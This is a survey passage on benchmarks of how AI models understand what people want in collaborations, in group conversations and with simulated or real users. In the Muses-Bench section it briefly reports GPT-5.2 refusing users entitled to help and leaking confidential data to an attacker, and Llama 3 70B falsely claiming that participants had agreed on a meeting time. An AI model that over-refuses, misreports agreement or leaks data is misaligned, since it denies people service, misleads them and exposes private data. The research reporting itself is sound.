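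A model may also score higher because it usually plays with a copy of itself, which probably interprets descriptions of a pattern the same way the model tends to write them. A high score could therefore overstate how well the model would do with a person, who has different habits and may not adjust to the model's.

### A puzzle with a person

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) paired people with a model on a puzzle that psychologists had developed to study pairs of people. A helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to recreate the pattern from the helper's typed instructions. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more that used the same pieces in different arrangements, so they had good reason to agree on names for the pieces.

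Forty people played with GPT-4.1, half as helper and half as worker. In half of the pairs, the helper received a picture of the worker's progress after each move, while the other pairs had to rely on words.

Pairs completed significantly more puzzles correctly when the helper could see a picture of the worker's progress, as pairs of people had in earlier studies. GPT-4.1 could use the picture to notice and correct a mistake. But the pairs did not get more accurate from one puzzle to the next, with or without the picture.

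The messages suggest why. People shortened their descriptions as they went along, eventually calling a piece just "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept repeating long ones such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". People also adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, it mentioned ID numbers its software used for the pieces, and some people began using these numbers in their instructions, although they then had to remember them or ask for a list. So some of the pairs' success came from people doing extra work.

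The pairs asked for clarification and repaired mistakes less when the helper could not see the worker's progress, which is when they most needed to. In earlier studies, people who lost sight of each other's work talked more to make up for it. In one exchange, GPT-4.1 told a person where to put a piece, and the person asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. It could have asked the person to describe what was on the board. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people gave up checking because it did little good.

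The study did not test pairs of people for comparison, and some of the earlier studies used speech, so typing may explain part of the difference. It also tested only one model, from 2025, and the researchers warn that others may behave differently. Failing to learn over four puzzles is still a serious weakness in a partner, and clembench's scores would not show it because each game starts afresh.

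A written test would not reveal this either. One person asked GPT-4.1 to place a cream piece with horizontal lines, then had to tell it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle the person asked for the same piece, and GPT-4.1 made the same mistake and had to be corrected again. If a written item had described the first correction and asked which way the person wanted the lines to run, GPT-4.1 might well have answered correctly. The problem appeared only because the person needed the piece again and nobody reminded the model of the correction.

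## Conversations with several people

Suppose the cook and her helper have a voice assistant on the worktop. The cook glances at the salad her helper is making and asks, "Is it ready?" The assistant is timing the bread and could answer, but she is asking about the salad. Later, while the helper is in the cellar, the cook tells the assistant that dinner has moved from seven to eight. When he comes back, he says he will put the steaks on at ten to seven. The cook has her head in the fridge and doesn't hear him. The assistant tells him the new time, but he says he would rather eat at seven and asks it to set the alarm for then.

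When two people talk, each can usually assume that the other is speaking to them. With three, a speaker may address a listener, include them without expecting an answer, or not have them in mind at all. The assistant only overhears the question about the salad, so it should stay silent. The remark about the steaks is for anyone in the room. Nobody has asked the assistant anything here either, but it should speak because it knows something the helper doesn't. By the end, the assistant understands exactly what both people want but can't give it to both of them.

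Even people find it hard to tell who is addressing whom. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) compared models with people, using recordings of four-person meetings. Trained annotators had earlier labelled the addressee of each remark with access to the whole conversation, and they agreed only moderately (0.45–0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Models that read only the transcript were better than people at predicting who would speak next, although the people were not native speakers of English. The best model at identifying the addressee, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still did worse than people.

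### Who is talking to whom

In *MSIU-Bench*, Du, He and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models questions about short videos of group conversation. Some clips came from a camera worn by one participant, and others from games of Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles. The questions cover who is speaking, whom they are addressing, whom a word like "she" refers to, and how these change during the clip.

Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 66% on the main set of tasks. It correctly interpreted 81% of the pronouns but scored only 47% on the tasks about change. It identified 14% of the changes in which a speaker turned from the camera wearer to another person, and 25% of those in the other direction. It also tended to count the wearer as a participant in exchanges that the wearer had no part in, and did so for 101 of 150 remarks.

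Larger models did not always do better. In the video-SALMONN 2 Pro family, the main score rose from 42% to 46% between the 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions, while the score on change fell from 38% to 23%. The drop probably doesn't mean that the larger model understands less. Random guessing on the three change tasks would score about 22%, assuming four options for the question about participation. And when Du and colleagues asked only whether anything had changed, weighting clips with and without a change equally, every model scored between 48% and 54%, where chance is 50%. Neither version could detect a change reliably, so the smaller one may have scored higher only because it favoured answers that happened to be common.

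An assistant that assumes it is part of every conversation will interrupt. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with O-IN-Bench, a set of 1,000 generated videos in Chinese and English. Each video shows an everyday scene in which someone may want help from an assistant on a video call, and the model either replies or outputs a marker for silence. Some videos come in pairs that differ in one condition, such as whether the speaker is talking to the assistant or to a friend.

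In the pairs about talk between friends, the five best models made the same decision for both videos 71% of the time on average, because they kept answering people who were talking to each other. When the difference was that the user had withdrawn the request, they did so in only 8% of pairs. They could therefore keep quiet, but often failed to notice that a remark was not for them. Judging from the percentages, there were only 18 pairs about talk between friends, and results varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made this error in 16 of them and Gemini 4 Argon in only 5, although their overall scores were almost equal.

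O-IN-Bench also separates finding the request from meeting it. A grader makes three yes-or-no judgments: whether the reply is in the user's language (*L*), whether it addresses the right person and request in a suitable form (*I*, for intent), and whether its content fits the facts and constraints of the scene (*C*). For videos that call for a reply, the score is

*L* × *I* × (1 + *C*) / 2

so a reply to the right request earns half a point, and a reply that also meets its requirements earns a full point. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the overall leader, passed 74% of the intent judgments but only 43% of the content judgments. The gap is not simply between understanding and doing, because a reply that overlooks what a second person needs can pass on intent and fail on content. When a reply had to satisfy several people, the best score was 25.9 out of 100, on what the scores imply were 27 examples.

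Mishearing does not explain these results for the strongest models, because their scores hardly changed when they also received the request in writing. The weakest models improved a great deal with the written request.

### Telling voices apart

Hearing is a much bigger problem in *MP-Bench*, in which Shih, Kuan and colleagues (2026) had each voice agent talk with three synthetic voices. One of its games has two teams, each with a leader and a follower. When a leader says a word, the other team's follower has to answer. An agent that is Rose's follower should speak after Mia, who leads the other team, and stay silent after Rose. All 12 agents scored between 46% and 53% at choosing whether to speak, where chance is 50%.

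To find out whether the rules were the problem, the researchers made 50 dialogues in which one person explains the game and plays it with the agent. GPT-Realtime scored 76% and Gemini 2.5 Live scored 68%, whereas both scored 48% in the group version. The agents could evidently follow the rules to some extent, but they also didn't have to tell voices apart with only one speaker.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49% in the group game when it read a transcript without speaker labels, and 98% when each line had a label such as "Speaker 1". Shih and colleagues conclude that agents fail at recognising speakers by sound, not at reasoning about turns.

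The contrast is partly built in, however, because the researchers kept only dialogues in which a language model could identify everyone with the labels but not without them. Another result also fits the explanation less neatly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro listened to the recordings, it gave the right name in 78% of the questions about who had said what in a discussion, but it scored only 53% in the game. Recognising a voice from one word may be harder than recognising it from an argument, or the model may respond when it should stay silent. In either case, the game is weak evidence of whether agents understand what people want.

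### When to speak

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should AI Chime In?* by asking the participants in each conversation. In groups of two to four, 89 people held 35 typed chats about research or about plans for trips and events. Afterwards they wrote factual messages that would have helped, such as the price of a hotel, and marked the best moment for each one and the range of moments they would have accepted.

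Models then had to choose when to send each message. With the full transcript, they picked a moment that at least one person considered ideal 58% of the time. When they saw one turn at a time and had to commit without seeing the rest, they did so only 19% of the time, and 46% of their choices came before anyone would have welcomed the message. In nearly 93% of the justifications that the researchers examined, the models argued only that the message was relevant, and they almost never considered waiting. The helper's mention of steaks makes it a good time to say that dinner has moved, but the same message could have waited if he had been describing his holiday.

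Outsiders who did the live task chose an ideal moment 24% of the time, above the models' average but below the 33% of the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. One participant's ideal moment matched another's only 41% of the time, although it usually fell within the range the other would accept, so judging a model against a single correct moment would be unfair. Even the live version is a static test, because it replays an old chat.

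Models can also speak too little. *When2Speak* (2026) reports that four models trained on when to join a group conversation stayed silent on 74–79% of the turns where they should have spoken, and interrupted on fewer than 1% of the turns where they should have stayed silent. Whether an assistant talks too much or too little evidently depends on its training, and the right balance depends on how harmful an interruption is compared with a missed warning.

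OpenAI taught ChatGPT to decide when to respond and when to stay quiet in group chats. Group chats were a pilot feature, and OpenAI began closing them in July 2026 to simplify the product, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*.

### Who heard what

The assistant could correct the helper only because it kept track of what he had missed. Kim and colleagues built FANToM in 2023 to test this skill. It is a false-belief test, like the popcorn story, but set in a group conversation. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes characters who leave a conversation that continues without them and later return, so each hears a different part. The model must answer questions about what one character believes, or what one character thinks another believes.

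*OSCToM* (2026) reports a score of 76% for a specially trained model with 8 billion parameters, the highest among the models it compares. If its questions were the two-choice kind used in *Mind the Perspective*, guessing would score 50%. Scores from different studies are hard to compare because they are based on different questions. *Social World Models* (2025) samples 64 conversations from a shorter version of the benchmark, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) uses results from a version corrected after researchers found errors.

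Tracking who heard what is also not enough to answer correctly. *Mind the Perspective* describes one case in which a program correctly reconstructed what each character had witnessed, then made a mistake connecting the question to the relevant fact. As in the earlier false-belief stories, the model never has to help the character, which here would mean telling him what he missed.

### Disagreements nobody has noticed

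People sometimes need help because they think they agree when they don't. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, trained models to interrupt a group when its members hold contradictory beliefs about their task. The model asks a question that makes the others slow down and look at the evidence again, but it doesn't give the answer.

One task is a well-known logic puzzle. The group sees four cards, marked D, A, 4 and 7, and has to choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 4 is useless, since the rule allows any letter behind an even number. If one member wants to turn over only A and another wants the 4, the model might ask whether turning over the 4 would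 help test the rule.

The researchers trained the interrupting model in six ways and ran 50 conversations with each version. Groups solved the puzzle 49% of the time when the model was trained with a method designed for this kind of interruption, compared with 35–42% for the other five methods. Agreement did not reliably predict success, since groups with some of the other versions agreed on slightly more statements about the cards but chose the right cards less often.

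The group members were also language models, and one result suggests caution about how they behaved. In a second condition, Nath and colleagues told them to acknowledge each interruption but not act on it. The success rate rose to 53% for the specially trained version and also rose for three of the others. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness and suggest that later interruptions can make up for ones the group ignored. But if groups do at least as well when told to disregard the advice, it is unclear how much the advice was helping. The published results also don't include groups with no interrupter. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) proposes a more realistic design, in which three people talk in text and an AI facilitator can step in unprompted.

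### Whose intent counts

When the cook wants to eat at eight and her helper at seven, understanding them better does not settle what the assistant should do. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the problem as a choice of the action *a* that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + …

Here *U*₁(*a*) is how well action *a* serves the first person and *w*₁ is how much that person counts. The action must also respect any rules about who can overrule whom and who may know what.

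Suppose we rate how well each dinner time suits the two of them, out of 10:

| Dinner | Cook | Helper | Total, equal weights | Total, cook counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 7:30 | 7 | 7 | **14** | 21 |
| 8:00 | 10 | 3 | 13 | **23** |

With equal weights, half past seven is the best time. If the cook's ratings count double, perhaps because it is her kitchen, eight is best. The assistant could learn the ratings from what the two people say, but the weights have to come from somewhere else, such as a house rule or an agreement between them.

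Yang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by supplying the rules. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, tests 26 models in simulated workplaces. In the first scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it, and the model should follow the person with more authority. In the second, the model guards confidential data that only some people may see. In the third, it has to find a meeting time that suits everyone. A good score in the first scenario shows that a model can apply a ranking, but it doesn't show whether the ranking is fair.

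Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94% to 87%. Some models may also rely on their own assumptions about who matters. When the researchers gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and stated that titles did not count, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by about 7 points, while three other models were unaffected. The models had to answer all the requests in a single turn, so they could not point out the conflict and ask the users to resolve it, as a tactful assistant probably would.

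*Silent Arbitration* (2026) examines conflicts between instructions, rather than between people, that no rule settles. It puts two opposing personas, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, in one prompt and gives them equal standing.

### The same task with fewer people

To show that a model fails because it is talking with a group, researchers need to give it the same task with and without the other people. The one-player game in MP-Bench is close to this comparison, and Yang and colleagues make a fuller one by rerunning all three of their scenarios with a single user.

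For meetings, the participants' calendars and constraints stayed the same, but one organiser spoke for everyone. For confidential data, the model talked to only one person, either the one trying to get the data improperly or someone entitled to it. Each cell of the table gives the score with several users, then with one.

| Model | Meetings arranged | Data protected | Entitled users served |
|---|---|---|---|
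| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% → 90% | 78% → 90% | 97% → 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% → 94% | 100% → 68% | 60% → 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% → 77% | 98% → 94% | 55% → 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69% → 90% | 97% → 89% | 90% → 99% |

All four models were much better at arranging meetings when there was a single organiser. But three of the models protected data better when other users were present. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing in groups but leaked data in about a third of its conversations alone with an attacker. Testing only in groups would have missed those leaks, though it would have shown that GPT-5.2 is so cautious in groups that it refuses to help people it should help. When instructions conflicted, two models were more accurate in the single-user version, GPT-5.2 was about as accurate, and Claude was less accurate.

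Having more speakers may not in itself make a conversation harder for models. *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction* (2026) found no significant relation between the number of speakers in a recording and how well its model predicted turns, though the model did somewhat worse when people talked over one another. *MultiTalk* (2026) attributes weak group behaviour in open speech models mainly to training on two-person conversations. Training one such model on group conversations more than tripled its score on a test of group skills. On MSIU-Bench, extra training also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score for tracking who was taking part from 25% to 63%, but raised its scores for matching remarks to speakers by only about 6 points.

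The meetings are the best evidence that it is harder to give people what they want when they are in a group, because the model reads text labelled with each speaker's name and so can't mix up their voices. Some of the gap may still come from the simulated participants, who have to negotiate with one another, while the organiser only reads out calendars. Replacing the program that played the participants with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points. Other failures are clearly the model's. In one conversation, Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on a time, although one participant had explicitly said that it clashed with something else.

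## Simulated users with hidden or changing goals

In Muses-Bench, language models played the people who had to agree on a meeting time. A program that plays a person in a test is called a simulated user. Researchers can run thousands of conversations with simulated users without recruiting anybody, and they know each user's goal in advance, as they do in the small shared worlds. How closely simulated users behave like people is a separate question, but researchers can use them to test how a model responds when someone reveals a goal slowly or changes it.

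### A customer with instructions

Many of these tests follow τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024. One language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the model under test plays the company's assistant. The first model gets instructions that specify what the customer wants, which are not shown to the assistant.

Suppose a simulated customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, but at first says only that she wants to exchange something. The assistant asks about the order, looks it up in the shop's database, finds out what sort of keyboard she wants and checks the shop's written rules. Then it makes the exchange by calling a function that changes the database. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The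 assistant can ask its questions in any order, but it fails if it orders a quiet keyboard, even if it was polite, because the correct state includes one particular replacement.

τ-bench also measures consistency with a score called pass^*k*, the chance that an assistant succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 0.9⁸ chance of succeeding eight times in a row, or about 43%. In a successor, τ²-bench (2025), the simulated user can act as well as talk, for example by changing the settings on a phone while the assistant gives directions.

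The final database shows whether the customer got what she wanted, but not whether the assistant found out what that was or guessed. Yang and colleagues also object that the customers in such tests are too ideal, because real ones are often vague or uncooperative, or change their minds.

### A request in pieces

Researchers can make a simulated user vaguer by having her give her request bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut 600 requests from existing written tests into pieces. One school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the cut-up version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. She gives his speed, the target and the melting rate later, in separate messages.

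GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plays the user. It is given all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, picking the one that best fits the conversation so far and rewording it. The conversation ends when the model under test answers correctly or no pieces are left.

The tasks included writing Python functions, querying databases and summarising documents. The researchers ran each request ten times with each of 15 models. On average, models scored 39% lower when the request came in pieces than when it came all in one message.

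As a control, the researchers gave the models all the pieces in a single list, with an instruction to take every point into account. Scores were about 95% of those for the full request, so the rewording itself did little to lower them. Rewording can have a larger effect when a model has to search for documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that cutting a question into pieces changes what the search finds, even if the meaning stays the same.

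Laban and colleagues also measured aptitude separately from reliability. For each request, they defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the request came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. A model that failed on one run could therefore often succeed on another.

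Models tended to propose complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those answers. For example, a model told about the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60 might answer "three hours", then adjust that answer when told about the melting instead of starting again. In the two models tested with different numbers of pieces, even two pieces caused the problem.

The simulated user may cause part of the problem, because it is designed to reveal pieces of the task rather than correct mistakes. A real person who got the answer "three hours" might say she hadn't finished. But the simulated user always supplies everything the task requires, and real users may not. Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem in real conversations, but we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters more.

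### Goals that change

Jay's problem stays the same throughout the conversation, and only the model's knowledge of it grows. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), Jihoon Tack, Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville let the goal itself change. They treat an intent as a function, which is what the user wants done, plus arguments, which are the details. "Find me a vegan restaurant in New York" has the function "find a restaurant" and the arguments "vegan" and "New York". In slightly simplified notation, the intent at turn *t* is

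*I*ₜ = (*f*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *R*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

where *f* is the function, *C* is the set of arguments, *R* is the part of *C* that the user has revealed so far, and *y* is the correct answer. Three things can happen from one turn to the next:

| Change | Example | Function | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | "I'm vegan." | stays the same | stay the same, but the model learns another |
| Revision | "Make that Brooklyn." | stays the same | one gets a new value |
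| Switch | "Now book me a table." | changes | shared ones carry over |

A new set of conversations would normally need a new answer key. To avoid this, the researchers take a question with a known answer from an existing test and make it what the user wants in the last turn. A language model then writes the earlier turns, including wrong details for the user to correct and other tasks for her to move on from. In Jay's case, she might first ask how many snowballs he will have by lunchtime, say that he makes 30 an hour, correct this to 20, and only then ask how long he needs to reach 60. Only the final answer is scored, so the original key still works. GPT-5.1 checked that the invented details did not change the right answer.

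In the main test, each conversation had two reveals, two revisions and two switches across up to seven user messages. The table shows the accuracy of four of the nine models on the original question and after all the changes.

| Model | School maths | Database queries | Research questions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
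| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5% → 78.5% | 76% → 53% | 36% → 15% | 76% → 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% → 82.0% | 72% → 66% | 49% → 34% | 72% → 0% |

The strongest models solved nearly all the maths problems when they got each one in a single message, so difficult arithmetic can't explain the drop. GPT-5.5's score fell from 198 out of 200 to 161. It fell much less on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real problems in software projects, going from 86% to 80%. But the researchers used only 50 of those tasks, so the difference is three tasks and could easily be chance.

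Switches lowered maths scores the most. GPT-5.5 scored 96% when the conversation contained only reveals, 97% with only revisions and 87.5% with only switches. A switch is harder to handle because only some of what the user said about the old task still applies. The study does not report human scores on the same conversations, so it is unclear how many of these errors a careful person would also make.

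GPT-5.1's zero on SWE-bench Verified has a different cause. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero there, although they solved 84% and 56% of the tasks when each was given in one message. The software allowed 100 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a test) per user message. According to the researchers, several models reached this limit, and fewer than 4% of calls ran or changed code, while the rest were for searching and reading. These models may have understood the final request but not finished the work.

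The budget also varied by model. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 tended to hit the limit, so the researchers gave them 200 calls. DeepSeek's unchanged 76% therefore doesn't show that it follows changing goals better than GPT-5.1, which might also have done well with 200. Wasting 100 calls on reading files is a fault in a coding assistant, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the user.

In the maths and database conversations, the program wrote the user's messages in advance, so these tests are static despite their many turns. A model that asked whether the 20 snowballs an hour still applied would only get the next message in the script. The results therefore show how well models keep up with a user, but not whether they would check with her when unsure.

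### Losing track or misreading

Perhaps these models understand people well enough but lose track of long conversations. If so, the tests measure memory more than understanding of intent.

Tack, Laban and Neville tested how conversation length affects GPT-5.1's accuracy in school maths. With four user messages and one change of each kind, it answered 87% of the questions correctly. Adding three messages that only repeated earlier ones barely changed the score (87.5%), but seven messages with two changes of each kind lowered it to 82%. The number of messages therefore mattered less than the number of changes. The control isn't perfect, because a repeated message also reminds the model what the user said. Seven messages is also still a short conversation.

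*MIRAGE* (2026) gives some evidence about longer conversations. It tests how assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 kept 94% of its correct answers between the states labelled "d0" and "d80k", which presumably refer to the amount of conversation in between. Open models did much worse, so forgetting may still matter for them.

The evolving-intent study also asked GPT-5.1 at the end of each turn what the user currently wanted, and another model graded its answers. GPT-5.1 was right 96–99% of the time after reveals and revisions, 89% after one switch, and 82% after two. This is fairly direct evidence that the model sometimes misreads the user's current goal, most often after switches, which also lower its scores most.

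To measure how much this misreading lowers scores, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the user's current intent with each message. On database queries where the user's intent switched twice, its score rose from 65% to 75%. It scored 80% when given the original question in one message, so stating the intent recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The remaining five points could be chance, since there were only 100 questions, or the earlier messages may have made the model less accurate.

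Laban and colleagues found stronger signs of distraction. On four of their tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when it received the request in pieces over a conversation. It scored 76.6% when a final message repeated all the pieces, and 90.9% when it received the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o had the whole request in both of the last two cases, so the earlier conversation evidently lowered its score.

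Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models get lost because they guess what a typical user would want, when a particular user often wants something else. They add a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. On the same four tasks, GPT-5.2 scored about 91% with the full request, 48.5% with the request in pieces, and 72.6% when the mediator combined the pieces.

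They also tried a memory tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%. This is good evidence that forgetting is not the main problem, but weaker evidence that misreading the user is, because the mediator follows guidelines drawn from earlier failures, and one example in them is to ignore the AI's responses. The assistant then never sees its own wrong answers, so the mediator may help as much by removing those answers as by working out what the user meant.

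Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks information they need. That may be true with real users, but in this test the user has stated every detail by the end, and models do well when they get the same details as a list.

If old answers were the main distraction, removing them should restore most of the lost performance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tried this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which is newer than GPT-5.5. They first repeated the original comparison. When the request came in pieces, scores still fell by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19–22 points for three older models, so newer models may cope better.

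The researchers then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were, and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on function-calling tasks and fell by 13 on writing code, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often useful. On the tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the change turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures.

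Old answers therefore do harm in some conversations but explain little of the average drop. It is puzzling that the model still does much worse without the replies than with the list, since it has all the user's messages in both cases. One possible reason is that the list comes with an instruction to complete the task using every point, while a conversation may end with a remark about melting snowballs, which the model has to recognise as a request to redo the whole calculation. Failing to recognise this would be misreading in the ordinary sense, but Li and colleagues did not test for it.

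The signals that users give may also explain why the studies' results differ. GPT-5.2 fell from 94.5% to 69.6% on school maths in Liu and colleagues' test, but GPT-5.1 fell only from 98% to 97% when Tack and colleagues' user revealed two details late. Tack and colleagues' user introduces new details with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which make it clear that the model should reconsider its earlier answer. The two tests also differ in other ways, including how finely they divide the problem.

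### When asking costs something

Yang and colleagues' RUT-Bench covers a wider range of difficult users. Each of its 234 tasks has seven versions, one with an ideal user and six with users who are difficult in different ways, such as by leaving out details, contradicting themselves or being hostile. Five leading proprietary models averaged 42.9% with the ideal user, 39.3% when the user "switched goals" and 23.5% when the user left out details.

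The small effect of switching in RUT-Bench does not necessarily contradict the evolving-intent results, because the two studies use "switching" differently. In RUT-Bench, the user brings up unrelated side goals and the model has to stay focused on the original task, whereas in the evolving-intent conversations it has to follow the user to a new task.

The low scores also reflect failures other than misread intentions. Even with the ideal user, no model reached 45%, because success requires calling the tools in an acceptable order as well as producing the right result. A wrong order was the most common failure in the four models that the researchers examined closely. Some of the drop on underspecified requests may also come from penalising reasonable questions. Yang and colleagues checked that the missing details could be inferred from the context, and they wrote the user's messages in advance,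 with fewer than two per conversation on average, so an assistant that asks about a missing detail can't count on an answer.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a benchmark in which the user does answer questions. It adapts tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench. Each task starts with a faulty request, and the researchers verify that the fault makes a difference or, if the fault is only indirect or rambling wording, that it makes none. They use 11 types of fault, which they also looked for in sessions with a deployed assistant.

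In one task, a shopper wants wide-leg, regular-fit, tummy-control jeans in black, size 3X-Large, for under $20. Fourteen purchases would satisfy her. Her message leaves out the price limit and asks for "options that fit my budget". Two language models independently work out how the message differs from the full request, and the researchers keep it only if the models agree. A program then checks that the price is missing from the text and runs the search with the request as worded. It finds 25 suitable purchases instead of 14, so the omission matters. These checks rejected 31% of the candidate requests for WebShop and nearly half of those for τ²-bench. They are a clear improvement on labels based only on someone's reading of a text.

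The shopper also has limited patience. In the default setting she starts with ten points. A question costs two, a wrong answer that she rejects costs four, and searching the shop is free. When the assistant can no longer afford to talk to her, it has to submit a final answer. In terms of patience alone, the rule from the cupcake example says to ask when

(1 − *p*) × 4 > 2, or *p* < 0.5

that is, when the assistant's best guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

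The shopper may also change her mind without saying so. She might drop the size requirement, want grey jeans instead of black, add a requirement for faux fur, or look for different jeans altogether. Sometimes a question from the assistant prompts the change. In the default setting, her goal changes at most once, and her later replies reflect the new goal, so the assistant can discover it. But a change can take effect just as the assistant submits an answer, so the assistant may first learn of it when she rejects jeans she would have accepted a moment earlier.

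Zhang and colleagues compared an assistant that never asks questions with seven that use published methods for asking them and three of their own. All were based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives average success, with partial credit for WebShop purchases that meet some of the requirements.

| Assistant | WebShop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
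| Just Ask, a plain questioning method | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Best published method | 56.0% | 70.2% | 59.0% |
| Best of the researchers' own | 58.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |

The best method beats never asking by about 5 points on WebShop, 22 on retail tasks and 13 on airline tasks. Plain questioning achieves most of the retail gain, so more elaborate methods add fairly little there. The airline scores vary by several points between runs, so the differences among the better methods are hard to interpret.

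Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking helps more in the τ²-bench tasks because mistakes have more serious consequences there. Partial credit probably matters too, since a shopper who gets the right jeans in the wrong colour still counts as partly satisfied. But asking doesn't always help. Belief Graph, a published method, scored 45.6% on WebShop, well below the assistant that never asks.

Asking questions is especially useful when the customer's goal has changed without notice. In retail tasks with such a change, the assistant that never asks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 62% for the best method. Without asking, an assistant can learn of the change only indirectly, mainly when the customer rejects an answer, and two rejections use up most of the customer's patience.

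Drift-Bench++ also tests whether a successful assistant found out what the customer wanted, which τ-bench's database check does not. A success is "earned" if the assistant uncovered every hidden requirement before its final answer, and "inferred" if it did not. On WebShop, the best published method scored 26.6 points of earned success and 26.0 of inferred success, so about half of its success involved some guessing.

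The label "earned" is slightly misleading, because an assistant also gets credit for requirements it learns from a rejection or from looking things up. On retail tasks, the assistant that never asks has 27.6 points of earned success. The one with the highest overall success has only 31.5, although it succeeds far more often. So asking helped mostly in conversations where some requirement remained hidden. Questions can still reduce how much an assistant has to guess in those conversations. For example, an assistant that learns three of a customer's four hidden requirements has only one left to guess, but it gets no earned credit even if it guesses correctly.

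## Experiments with real users

A high score on τ-bench shows that an assistant can serve simulated customers. To test whether it would do as well with people, researchers can give the simulated customers' instructions to human participants and leave everything else unchanged. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this for all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. "Sim2Real" is a robotics term for the step from simulation to reality.

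The researchers recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played a customer who wanted, for example, a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Participants typed messages to an assistant based on GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey about it. Three separate groups of participants covered all the tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers.

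The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, according to τ-bench's database check. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A developer who tested only with that model would overestimate the assistant's success rate with people by about 14 percentage points.

### Customers who are too helpful

One customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, a participant typed only the name and postcode. The look-up failed, so the assistant had to ask again. When later asked which order it was, the participant wrote, "I am not sure."

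GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with the participant's eight.

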